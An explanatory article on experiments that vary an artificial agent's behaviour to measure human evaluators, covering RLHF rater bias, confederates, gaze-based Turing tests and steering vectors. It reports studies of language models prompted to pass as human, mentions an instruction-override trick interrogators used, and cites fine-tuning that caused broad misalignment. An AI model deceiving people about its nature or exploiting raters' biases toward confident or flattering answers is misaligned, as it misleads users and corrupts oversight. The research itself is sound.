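# Using parametrized artificial agents to study human evaluators

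## What it means to measure the judge instead of the agent

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers that contain the same wrong date. One states the date flatly, and the other puts "probably" in front of it. A rater whose job is to mark errors catches the error in the hedged answer but misses it in the flat one.

Companies that build AI systems depend on many judgments of this kind. People score answers, watch software agents at work and look for flaws, and developers use the results to train and test their models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in such data, including a preference for fluent but wrong answers, a preference for long answers, and drift in raters' standards over time. An evaluator is a person whose judgment of an AI system is used to train, test or supervise it, and evaluators' errors can end up in the systems they judge.

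An ordinary evaluation holds the judge fixed and asks about the agent, so a low score counts as a fact about the model. The method described here swaps the two. An experimenter builds a parametrized agent, which is an artificial agent with one or more features of behaviour that the experimenter can set to chosen values. The feature in question, the behaviour parameter, might be how often the agent makes mistakes or how assertively it writes. The experimenter varies it and records what the evaluator does. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, proposed the same arrangement for robots: change the parameters of the artificial partner, and examine the effect on the human one. In shorthand:

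response = f(agent behaviour, judge, situation)

The response is whatever the judge does, such as giving a score or pressing "approve". The judge term covers skill, tiredness and taste. The situation includes time pressure, pay and screen layout.

In everyday work, the agent's behaviour, the judge and the situation all change at once. If a company finds in its logs that raters miss more errors in confidently worded answers, the wording may be the cause. But the model may also write confidently on subjects where its errors are subtle, or the company may send those subjects to its newest staff. An experimenter can rule out those explanations by taking one answer with one error, writing a confident and a hedged version, and randomly assigning each judge to read one of them. The difference between the two groups' average responses then estimates the effect of the wording, because only chance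 decided which judges and situations went with which version. The experimenter has to compare averages because a judge who has read one version can't read the other as if for the first time. Comparing novices with experts, or rushed sessions with slow ones, shows who errs and when, but not which feature of the agent's behaviour caused the error.

The error in that example is a planted fault, meaning the experimenter put it there and so knows the correct judgment in advance. Knowing this ground truth lets the experimenter use differences in responses to measure mistakes.

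*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) used the same kind of manipulation on groups. The study randomly assigned 127 people from Chinese universities to eight conditions of a task in which partners work towards a shared description. In two of the conditions, AI agents made up a third of the group, and the researchers varied one trait, giving the agents high "adoption" in one condition and high "persistence" in the other. Each of the two had 16 human participants. These numbers fit a single group of 24 members per condition, in which case the 16 people influenced one another and the comparison is really between two groups. The participants were also the agents' partners and did not have an evaluator's duty to judge them, which takes several forms.

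### Who the evaluators are

A trainer rewards or punishes an agent while it learns. A rater scores or compares a model's outputs, often to produce training data. An overseer watches or reviews an agent's work and can stop or correct it. A red-teamer searches a model for flaws by trying to make it misbehave.

Evaluators make different mistakes in different roles. A trainer errs by rewarding a bad move, and a rater by accepting a wrong answer. An overseer typically errs by approving an action that should have been stopped, while a red-teamer may give up on a model that still has a flaw. So the experimenter has to choose an agent parameter to vary and an evaluator's response to measure that suit the role.

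### From ratings to a trained model

Raters' habits have the widest effect because developers use their ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts people's preferences by giving each answer a number, r, called its reward. Under a common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal rewards mean an even chance. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher rewards, using far more answers than any person could read. Careless errors favour no particular feature and partly cancel out, but if raters consistently favour some feature, the reward model gives answers with that feature higher rewards,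 and training pushes the original model towards it even on prompts that no rater saw.

Collecting more labels helps with random rater error but not with systematic bias. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, and coin flips replace a quarter of their labels. A then gets 65 percent of the labels (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50), a smaller lead that more labels would still make clearer. Now suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the more confident one 53 percent of the time instead of 50. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, confident wording then adds ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 units of reward, and more labels only make the estimate of this unearned bonus more precise.

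*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same shift from 0.50 to 0.53 to illustrate how a reward model learns bias caused by a rater's state. The paper adds that raters who share working conditions can share the bias, so hiring more raters from the same pool may not average it out.

Reward models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomized a share of the labels and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, and 0.532 with all of them. Shifting the labels systematically also did little harm. Bias matters when it depends on some feature of the answers. If a rater scores every answer a notch too high, the comparison between answers stays the same, but scoring only confident answers too high can change which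 one wins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken view, the learned reward also favours agreement.

A finished reward model is a poor guide to its raters' biases, so anyone who wants to know what the raters respond to has to test the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the superficial features it studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with human preferences. People, if anything, slightly disliked what the models rewarded, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. The paper's explanation is that training magnified small quirks in the data.

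### Actors, hidden operators and résumés

Social psychologists were running experiments on this pattern long before chatbots, using human actors whom they call confederates. Kuhlen and Brennan (2012), in *Language in dialogue*, describe the confederate as a sort of stimulus and the unsuspecting participant's behaviour as the outcome. An actor has a human presence that no program quite matches, but an actor's behaviour is hard to set to a value. In one experiment they discuss, the participant and the actor could both see an aeroplane, and the participant had just heard about a bird that supposedly only the participant could see. The actor then asked about "its wings". The researchers concluded that listeners at first ignore what the speaker can and cannot see. But the actor could secretly hear the participant's instructions and knew which questions were ambiguous. The researchers checked afterwards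 that the actor's timing had not differed between conditions, but tone of voice and stress could still have given participants a clue. Another team kept the hidden object hidden from its actor and came to roughly the opposite conclusion. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the actor's knowledge may not be the reason, but it is hard to rule out.

Participants also see through actors. In a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors give wrong answers to test whether the participant goes along, Kuhlen and Brennan report that between 39 and 61 percent of participants guessed the purpose. The actor's own knowledge also remains a problem. *Variation in Interactive Gestures by Visual Occlusion and Topic Complexity* used a student confederate who was trained regularly over three months and could not be kept fully blind to the hypotheses. *High-quality listening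 behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* adds that human partners grow practised in the role and may seem less authentic as a result.

A program doesn't get practised in this way unless someone changes it. Garvey and Blanchard (2025), in *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, offer researchers a toolkit for giving the actor's part to a language model, with configurable chatbot behaviour, randomized conditions and full transcripts. The experimenter's control is still incomplete, because changing the prompt is not the same as making that exact change in the model's behaviour, as noted in a set of slides from the National Academies. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a survey of the field, advises researchers to audit the conversation logs against criteria set beforehand.

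Using an artificial agent is realistic when studying evaluators, because their real job is to judge AI systems. Psychologists who use a robot as a stand-in for a person have to worry that people treat it differently. Wykowska and colleagues review brain-imaging studies in which regions associated with reasoning about other minds responded less to a robot opponent than to a supposed human one. Studies of evaluators avoid this problem, but it is still uncertain whether the agent's planted faults resemble real ones.

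In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, participants believe they are dealing with an intelligent system, but a hidden human operator controls it (Horizon CDT, *Performing the Wizards of Oz*, 2020). This lets researchers study reactions to technology that does not exist yet, but they can't know what the "machine" actually did unless someone measures the operator. Riek's *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (2012) reviewed 54 such experiments in human–robot interaction. Of these, 90.7 percent limited what the operator could produce, but only 11 percent limited what the operator could recognize, so many of the robots may have understood their users as well as a person does. Only 3.7 percent reported measuring the operator's errors, which is a serious gap if the goal is to learn how a judge responds to an agent's error rate.

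Experiments without a live partner offer the cleanest control. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American-sounding names. Before sending the résumés, they asked 30 people about each name and dropped names that did not reliably suggest the intended race, even some, like Jerome, that were distinctive in birth records. This is a manipulation check, a separate test of whether changing the parameter changed what it was meant to change.

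Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) varied the quality of the résumés as well as the names on them. Better credentials raised callbacks from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for African-American names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Varying only the names would have revealed the gap in callbacks, but not that employers seemed to respond less to better credentials when the name was African-American. Judges also differ from each other. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found an average gap of 2.1 percentage points in contact rates between white and Black names. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

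Résumé experiments are more realistic than most laboratory tests of evaluators because the employers believe they are making real decisions. But employers cannot question a résumé, and a callback is a crude outcome. The résumés also contain no planted fault for employers to catch, so unequal treatment of equal résumés shows bias without identifying any single callback decision as wrong.

The remaining alternative is to analyse existing ratings. This is inexpensive and the judgments are genuine, but the researcher controls nothing. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that employers see things about applicants that researchers using labour surveys do not, so two workers who look alike in the data may not have looked alike to the employer. Ratings have the same problem. If raters prefer longer answers, they may like length itself, or the longer answers may contain more of what the user asked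 for. Existing ratings are a good source of hypotheses, which an experiment with a parametrized agent can then test.

### The Turing test in reverse

The best-known test of an artificial agent by a human judge is the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which the judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The result shows what judges get wrong as much as how well the machine does, though people usually read it as a grade for the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw value in demonstrating "the particular foibles that human beings exhibit".

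In *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, Warwick and Shah (2016) study the fallibility of human judges in the Turing test, though some critics had called the use of such judges the test's great weakness. At the Royal Society in London in 2014, thirty judges each ran five tests, for a total of 150. In each test, the judge spent five minutes typing to a hidden human and a hidden machine side by side, then marked each as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah go through ten conversations in which the judge failed to identify the machine.

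As a measurement of judges, though, this has two weaknesses. The five machines were whole dialogue systems that differed in many ways, so a judge's mistake does not show which feature misled them. And the ten conversations were all picked because the judge failed, so they cannot be used to find how those conversations differ from ones where the judge succeeded, and can only suggest explanations, not test them.

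The solution is to change one feature of the agent and keep everything else the same. Wykowska and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot pointed or looked at a target after a delay that was either fixed by a program or taken from a human's key presses. Observers told the two apart more often than expected by chance, but didn't know which cues they were using. Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues went further in *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011). The participant's partner was always a program, and the researchers varied how often it followed the participant's gaze, from zero to six times out of six.

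## Virtual partners that test how people tell human from machine

The virtual face in that gaze experiment had a single setting. Two years earlier, Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009), in *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, had built a partner that reacts to a person continuously. The participant moves an index finger back and forth in a device that measures its position, while watching a hand on a screen do the same. A computer calculates the hand's next position from an equation for human coordination that takes the participant's movements as input. *The human dynamic clamp as a paradigm for social interaction* (2014) gave the method its present name, after a technique in which neuroscientists connect a living neuron to a simulated one.

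Experimenters can use a virtual partner to study how two partners respond to each other while knowing exactly how one of them works. When both partners are people, an experimenter can only give instructions, and either person's intentions may drift during the session.

### The equation behind the finger

In its simplest form, which Dumas, Lefebvre and colleagues (2018), in *The Human Dynamic Clamp*, set out, the equation describes the timing between the two fingers:

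dφ/dt = a sin φ + b sin 2φ

Here φ is the relative phase, or how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers bend together (in phase) and π, half a cycle, when one bends as the other straightens (anti-phase). The left side is the rate at which φ changes. The constants a and b set the strength of the two terms on the right. Both are negative in ordinary human coordination, so the first term pulls the fingers towards moving together, and the second pulls them towards whichever of the two patterns is nearer.

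When the fingers are nearly in phase, a small lead ε changes at a rate of about (a + 2b)ε, which is negative, so the lead shrinks and the pattern holds. Near anti-phase the rate is about (2b − a)ε, so the pattern holds only if b is more than half the size of a. This matches how people behave, since they can keep up either pattern at a slow pace but typically lose anti-phase as they approach two cycles a second.

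To animate a hand, the computer needs positions instead of a relative phase. Zhang, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced emotional responses during social coordination with a virtual partner*, give the version that it calculates, in which x is the position of the virtual finger, y is the position of the human one, and the marks ′ and ″ stand for velocity and acceleration:

x″ + (αx² + βx′² − γ)x′ + ω²x = [A + B(x − μy)²](x′ − μy′)

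The left side describes the virtual finger's own rhythm. Its natural pace is ω, and the bracket with α, β and γ keeps it swinging steadily by adding energy when the movement is small and removing it when the movement is large. The right side is the coupling, the influence of the human finger on the virtual one. The experimenter sets its strength with A and B. If both are zero, the virtual finger moves like a metronome, unaffected by the participant.

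The number μ sets the partner's "goal". Zhang and colleagues gave A and B negative values, so the right side opposes any difference between x′ and μy′. With μ = +1, this opposition weakens when the fingers move together, and with μ = −1 it weakens when they move in opposite directions. So the experimenter can turn a cooperative partner into a competitive one by changing the sign of μ. Later versions add a term, c sin(ψ − φ), that pulls the pair towards any relative phase ψ the experimenter chooses.

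Kelso and colleagues asked ten people to stay in phase with a virtual hand that was set to move in anti-phase by a negative value of μ. At the slower of two speeds, coordination was stable in 42.5 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent when the hand acted only as a metronome. At the faster speed it was stable in 2.5 percent of trials in both conditions, so the pace alone was enough to disrupt it. When participants did stay in phase, the hand's movements shrank until they were hard to see, because the coupling opposed its rhythm. Some people found that they could restore its movement by switching briefly to anti-phase, while others made their own movements smaller. The negative μ led some to complain in interviews afterwards that the machine was "messing" with them.

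### Arousal and the belief in a human partner

Those complaints were anecdotal, so Zhang and colleagues set out to measure the emotional reaction. They told 21 participants that either a computer or an experimenter would control the hand, and showed them that an experimenter could, but the equation controlled it throughout. In each of 80 trials, the participant and the hand coordinated for 8.2 seconds, and the program chose μ at random for each half. The participant then reported whether the partner had cooperated in each half and whether the partner was a human or a computer. Electrodes on the palm and elbow recorded changes in skin potential, which indicate how aroused a person is but not which emotion they feel.

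Participants called the partner human in 51.8 percent of trials. Their arousal was higher in those trials, both during the coordination (F(1, 3029) = 13.7, p < 0.001) and while they answered the questions. Arousal was also higher when the coordination was stable. Whether the partner shared the participant's goal had no detectable effect by itself.

These p-values are probably too low, because the analysis seems to have counted every half-trial as independent evidence even though many came from the same person. It left out two participants, and the remaining 19, with 80 trials of two halves each, make 3,040 half-trials, close to the 3,029 in the test. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because the participants formed the belief themselves, and a person who felt aroused may have concluded that the partner was human.

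An experimenter can avoid the second problem by assigning participants' beliefs about the partner. Caruana et al. (2017), in *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions*, had 48 students catch a burglar by exchanging glances with a virtual character. The same program controlled the character for everyone, but half of the students were told that a colleague was controlling it from the next room. Students who thought a person was in control were slower to make eye contact and more likely to try to guide the character before it was looking at them. They also responded faster when the character guided them, but they were faster at following an arrow too, so that difference may be unrelated to how they read the character's gaze. The study did not measure arousal, so it can't confirm the earlier finding, but it shows that a belief about the partner can change behaviour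 when the partner stays the same.

Dumas, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Dynamic Clamp Reveals the Fronto-Parietal Network Linking Real-Time Social Coordination*, report how human 20 participants judged the virtual hand to be. They describe the experiment as the same one, so their results are not an independent replication. Participants gave higher humanness ratings to partners set to cooperate than to partners set to compete, and the ratings dropped most when a partner competed for the whole trial. The effect was small (a partial η² of 0.022, or about 2 percent of the relevant variance). Participants identified the partner's goal correctly 80.3 percent of the time, yet their opinion of whether it had cooperated did not predict whether they called it human. Their humanness judgments followed the hand's actual behavior more closely than their opinion of that behavior, so asking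 only about the partner's goal would have missed the connection.

### A face that follows or avoids your gaze

The clamp experiments varied the partner's goal and left participants to guess it. Pfeiffer and colleagues instead told participants the partner's goal and varied its behaviour in small steps. They recruited 128 volunteers for five experiments (the group sizes they list add up to 130).

Each volunteer met a confederate, who then sat at another eye tracker about four metres away, behind a room divider. The volunteer's screen showed a virtual face. When the volunteer looked at the face, a grey square appeared on each side of it. The volunteer chose a square by looking at it, and the square turned blue. Between 350 and 600 milliseconds later, the face looked at either the same square or the other one. After six rounds, the volunteer pressed a button to say whether the other person or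 a computer program had been moving the face's eyes.

Each person judged 56 times whether a human or a program controlled the face, with each of the seven levels of gaze-following, from 0 to 6 rounds, appearing eight times in random order. It was always the program, so the results show what makes people answer "human" but can't show how well they detect a program.

The face's agreement with the volunteer rises steadily from 0 to 6 along this scale, but its predictability is highest at both ends, because a face that always looks away depends on the volunteer's gaze as strictly as one that always follows it. In the middle, at three out of six, the face's movements have no consistent relation to the volunteer's. A rising curve of "human" answers would suggest that people rely on agreement, while a U-shaped curve would suggest that they rely on predictability.

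Which curve appeared depended on the story that volunteers had heard about the other person:

- In the first experiment, the partner was naive. He did not know that the volunteer had to tell human from computer, so he could not deliberately help. The share of "human" answers rose as the face followed more often. The effect size, ω², which estimates the share of variation that the seven levels account for, was 0.12. By the paper's conventions this is moderate, and anything above 0.15 is large. The straight-line trend had an ω² of 0.26.
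- The partner in the second experiment was cooperative. He knew about the task and had instructions to make it easy, and both people would supposedly earn more for correct answers. Now the curve was U-shaped, and the effect was much larger, with an ω² of 0.38 overall and 0.47 for the U-shaped component. There was also a straight-line trend of 0.20, so the U was lopsided and agreement had not stopped mattering altogether.
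- A competitive partner, in the third experiment, would supposedly earn money by tricking the volunteer. The curve was flat, with no significant effect of gaze-following (p = 0.364).

These are reasonable inferences from the stories. A stranger who looks where you look seems to be responding to you. A helper who knows that you are trying to identify him will behave consistently, and always looking away is as clear a signal as always following your gaze. An opponent will avoid any pattern that might give him away, so no pattern is evidence that the partner is human.

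People therefore judged the same behaviour differently when their assumption about intent changed. A face that looked away six times out of six seemed mechanical to people who thought their partner was naive and human to people who thought it was cooperative, though the program was identical. A dose-response curve, which plots the evaluator's response against the value of the behaviour parameter, thus depends on what evaluators are told about the agent as well as on the agent itself. An experimenter who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that people take agreement as a sign of humanity, which is wrong when they expect help. An overseer who has heard that a software agent may be deceptive would plausibly also read its work differently from one who expects an assistant, but gaze experiments can't establish that.

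The cooperative group differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.001), but the difference between the naive and competitive groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The competitive group was also the smallest, with 21 people, so a weak effect may have gone undetected despite its flat curve. Besides the partner's intent, the stories changed what he knew and whether anyone could earn a bonus, so intent may not be the only cause of the differences.

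### Were the volunteers just counting?

Many volunteers wrote afterwards that they had expected a human to follow every time or look away every time, and had simply counted. If everyone did this, the experiment would measure people's theories about the task more than their experience of the partner. To test this, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran two further experiments in which volunteers also did mental arithmetic. A number from 2 to 9 appeared on the chosen square in each round, and the volunteer had to add up all six numbers and enter the total after making the judgment.

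The curves still appeared when volunteers had to do arithmetic. With a naive partner, the effect had an ω² of 0.24, and the pattern did not differ significantly from the one without arithmetic (p = 0.62). With a cooperative partner, ω² was 0.29, and the difference was also not significant (p = 0.31). These volunteers also reported using fewer strategies. So deliberate counting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

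Pfeiffer and colleagues also argue that the judgments are largely automatic. Among volunteers with a naive partner, those who did best at the sums relied more on gaze-following than the rest, with straight-line trends of 0.59 and 0.28 respectively. The researchers take high scores as a sign that the sums had distracted these people more. But the high scorers may just have been more attentive, or better at doing two things at once, and so had more attention to spare for the face. Response times are somewhat better evidence. With a naive partner, people who answered quickly relied on gaze-following, while slow responders showed no significant effect, which fits the idea that deliberation weakens the first impression. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to answer quickly, and they concede that some reasoning may take place between the last round and the button press.

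In the questionnaires, volunteers with a cooperative partner found the task easiest, rating it 2.59 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 4 (difficult), compared with 3.1 for those with a naive partner and 3.23 for those with a competitive one. They were also the most likely to name a specific criterion for their decisions. These answers suggest confidence, but the partner was virtual, so every "human" answer they gave was wrong.

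### Timing as a clue

Pfeiffer and colleagues kept the face's reaction times within a range that earlier participants had found natural. Hartz, Guth and colleagues also made timing a parameter in *Temporal Behavioral Parameters of On-Going Gaze Encounters in a Virtual Environment* (2021). Their virtual face draws each delay from a probability distribution and has separate settings for how likely it is to follow a gaze, seek eye contact or look at an object. They first chose values that looked natural to them, then measured the reaction times and gaze shifts of 33 people in the same environment so that later experimenters could base an agent on human data.

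Timing can reveal a machine because a simple program repeats a movement with exactly the same delay every time, which people cannot do. In the robot experiments that Wykowska and colleagues describe, observers could tell fixed delays from human ones without knowing how. In one version, the robot pointed, and an experimenter in another room set the human delays by pressing a key during the trial. In the other, the robot moved its gaze, and the human delays came from a recording of someone's key presses. Because no person was controlling the robot in the second version, observers must have been responding to something in its behaviour.

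*I Am Looking for Your Mind* made a broader change to the behaviour of iCub, a humanoid robot. The robot appeared to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally turned towards videos on a second screen. In one condition it reproduced a real person's head and eye movements, recorded in an earlier experiment, with all their variability. In the other it repeated a single pattern. People differed in how sensitive they were to these hints of human-likeness, and their pupil dilation predicted the differences. But the recorded behaviour was more varied and less predictable than the repeated pattern, so comparing the two can't isolate what people were sensitive to. An experimenter could find out by adding variability in steps, as Pfeiffer and colleagues did with gaze-following.

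### Language models with and without a persona

Text gives judges much more information than finger movements or gaze, but they often do little better with it. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges in 2025, covering conversation and five other tasks. In conversation, judges recognized human contributions as human 66 percent of the time but machine contributions as machine only 47 percent of the time. Telling judges beforehand that half of the responses came from humans made no significant difference. Information about intent did influence judges in the gaze experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Simple machine-learning programs did much better than the human judges, so the responses contained clues that people overlooked or misread.

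In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) varied the instructions given to language models. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers had played 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

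Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games with the persona and 36 percent without it. The figures for LLaMa were 56 and 38 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators in 23 percent of games, which confirmed that they could usually identify a weak machine. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Jones and Bergen later ran fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They report that a total of three suitably prompted systems reached at least 50 percent.

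The 73 percent figure is more interesting than a tie because it shows that interrogators responded to a difference between the person and the model, but usually took the model for the human. If they had seen no difference, they would have been right half the time. Their idea of how a human writes fitted the persona better than it fitted the actual humans.

Interrogators most often explained their choices by linguistic style (27 percent of games), such as a typo or a "humanly" choice of words, and by how the conversation flowed (23 percent). They cited knowledge and reasoning much less. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing about them. Interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried a standard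 trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, were right most often. But few people did this, and Jones and Bergen note that those who did may have been better judges anyway. Interrogators also tended to be right when they noticed that one partner did not know something "any AI should know".

These explanations come from the judges themselves, and many could only say that one partner felt right. The evidence for the persona's effect is stronger, because each interrogator met a randomly chosen version. But Jones and Bergen chose that persona after trying five prompts on seven models and keeping what worked best. It also changed many things at once, any of which could have swayed the interrogators. Slang and shyness probably came with shorter messages and less display of knowledge. Shorter messages would also have arrived sooner, since the software delayed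 each reply according to its length.

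## Setting the agent's behaviour and checking what changed

Jones and Bergen chose the instructions that GPT-4.5 received, but not the sentences it wrote. Pfeiffer and colleagues had much tighter control because they fixed how often the virtual face would follow the volunteer's gaze, but the face could do little except look left or right. With most parametrized agents, the more freely the agent can respond to the person judging it, the less the experimenter knows in advance about what it will do.

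### Scripts, checkpoints and planted faults

A fixed script gives the most control. The experimenter writes every word beforehand, so two versions of an answer can differ by a single "probably", and everyone in a group reads the same text. But the agent can't respond if a rater wants to know, for example, where a date came from, so fixed scripts work best for tasks that don't require interaction, like scoring finished answers. A branching script allows a little interaction, because the agent's next line depends on the person's last choice, but the experimenter has to foresee every choice and write a line for it.

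For agents that play games or control robots, experimenters can use training checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at different stages of its training. Early copies usually perform badly and late ones well, and the experimenter can measure each copy's skill by running it many times before anyone judges it. The copies can respond to whatever happens in the game, but the experimenter controls only their average skill, not the kinds of mistakes they make. If the weak copy tends to freeze and the strong one tends to move too early, people may be reacting to the freezing rather than to the lower skill.

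An experimenter can plant a fault in one part of an agent's work and leave the rest unchanged. The rest can be a model's genuine output, which makes the result more realistic than a full script. In a finished document, the fault stays where the experimenter put it. A live agent is harder to control. If the fault is a wrong date, for example, an overseer may ask about it and the model may correct it, so that overseer has seen a different agent from everyone else. The experimenter can prevent this by instructing the model to stand by its error, but that makes the agent stubborn as well as careless, which changes a second parameter.

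### Prompts and fine-tuning

The easiest way to change how a language model behaves is to write a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. The model can still respond to anything, but the experimenter controls only the instructions, so a prompt meant to change the style may also change the length, the vocabulary and even the advice itself.

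*Mind the Style* (2026) tried to limit these side effects. Participants had to find an embassy on a map, and some could ask a chatbot called NAVI for directions. The study randomly assigned each of these people to one of two versions of NAVI with different communication styles, one of which was brief and to the point. Both versions had to reveal the same fixed route one step at a time, so that the directions would not differ along with the style. Replies could still vary, because the model generates each one with some randomness.

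Prompts also have no units. "Very friendly" is presumably friendlier than "friendly", but nobody can say by how much, and the gap may differ between models.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes the model itself. The agent can converse as before, and its prompt needs no special instruction. But every level of the parameter needs its own round of training, and the training can affect behaviour unrelated to the examples. *AI Behavioral Science* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one narrow task, and its responses to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned. So if an experimenter fine-tunes one agent to be careless and another to be careful, the two may differ in much more than how careful they are.

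### How steering vectors work

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each token a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many traits correspond roughly to directions in that space.

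The simplest way to find such a direction is to compare averages. Researchers collect some responses that strongly show a trait and others that don't, run both sets through the model, and subtract one set's average activations at a given layer from the other's:

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)

Here h stands for the activations and v for the steering vector. Anything the two sets share, such as their subject matter, should mostly cancel out.

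*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used this method to find vectors for eight traits that its researchers associate with crises. They asked the model 40 questions for each trait and generated three responses per question, using contrasting prompts to bring out more or less of the trait. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. To decide where to apply each vector, the researchers tested it at many layers with the same strength. They chose the layer that brought out the trait most while keeping coherence at 50 or above.

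During a conversation, the program changes the activations at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets how much of the vector is added to the activations. Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (3, 1) in warm replies and (1, 2) in cold ones. The vector is the difference, (2, −1). If a token has activations of (2, 2), a λ of 0.5 moves them to (3, 1.5), in the warm direction, and a λ of −0.5 moves them to (1, 2.5), in the cold direction. A λ of zero changes nothing. The later layers compute from the shifted activations, so the model still responds to what the user writes, but more warmly or coldly.

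Because λ can be any number, an experimenter can raise it from 0.50 to 0.51, a smaller step than any rewording of a prompt allows. Equal steps in λ change the activations by equal amounts, but the behaviour may change unevenly. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model while it answered forced-choice personality questions, and its answers changed in jumps because it had only a few options. The steering also stopped working when the system prompt described a character. If the prompt described an extrovert, the answers remained those of an extrovert at every steering strength. An experimenter therefore has to test a vector with the exact prompt the agent will use in the experiment.

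### Five levels of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors to vary how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user, which made it possible to plot a dose-response curve for the chatbot's warmth. Its behaviour ranged from formal and impersonal to warm, when it joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and claimed to have had personal experiences. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which was possible with the model they used, Llama-3.1-70B, because its weights are public. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this model was far smaller than the most advanced systems.

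They did not find their vector by subtracting averages. Instead, they trained it on thousands of pairs of replies, each with a warm and a cold response to the same message. The training adjusts v to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(dβ[Δ_warm − Δ_cold])

In this formula, d is +1 or −1 at random, and Δ_warm is the amount by which adding dv to the activations raises the log-probability of the warm reply. Δ_cold is the corresponding amount for the cold reply, and β is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The quantity shrinks if adding the vector favours the warm reply (when d is +1) or if subtracting it favours the cold one (when d is −1). Training on both cases produces a single vector that can be added to make replies warmer or subtracted to make them colder. The researchers trained 32 vectors and chose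 one for layer 31 that changed warmth a lot with little loss of coherence.

They then compared steering with prompting, using a language model to score replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The models differed as well as the methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

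In a more convincing test, simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to change its style, for instance to act more like a tool. The steered model's score shifted by less than 0.25 points on average, while the scores of prompted models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5. Llama without steering was similarly easy to sway as the prompted models, so the stability came from the vector. Stability matters in an experiment because a participant who talks a cold agent into being friendly is no longer in their assigned condition. However, the test used strengths of ±1.5, and weaker steering may be easier to override.

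Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 people to check whether people notice the differences that a language model had scored. Each participant read three finished conversations at different strengths, then had a live one at a random strength (λ) between −1.5 and 1.5. They rated each conversation on six scales related to warmth, such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend", and on three related to coherence. They also ranked sets of four replies, and four chatbots that they talked to at the same time. Perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, while coherence showed no significant trend. In separate tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, the model's performance dropped more at ±1.5, so the main trials used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

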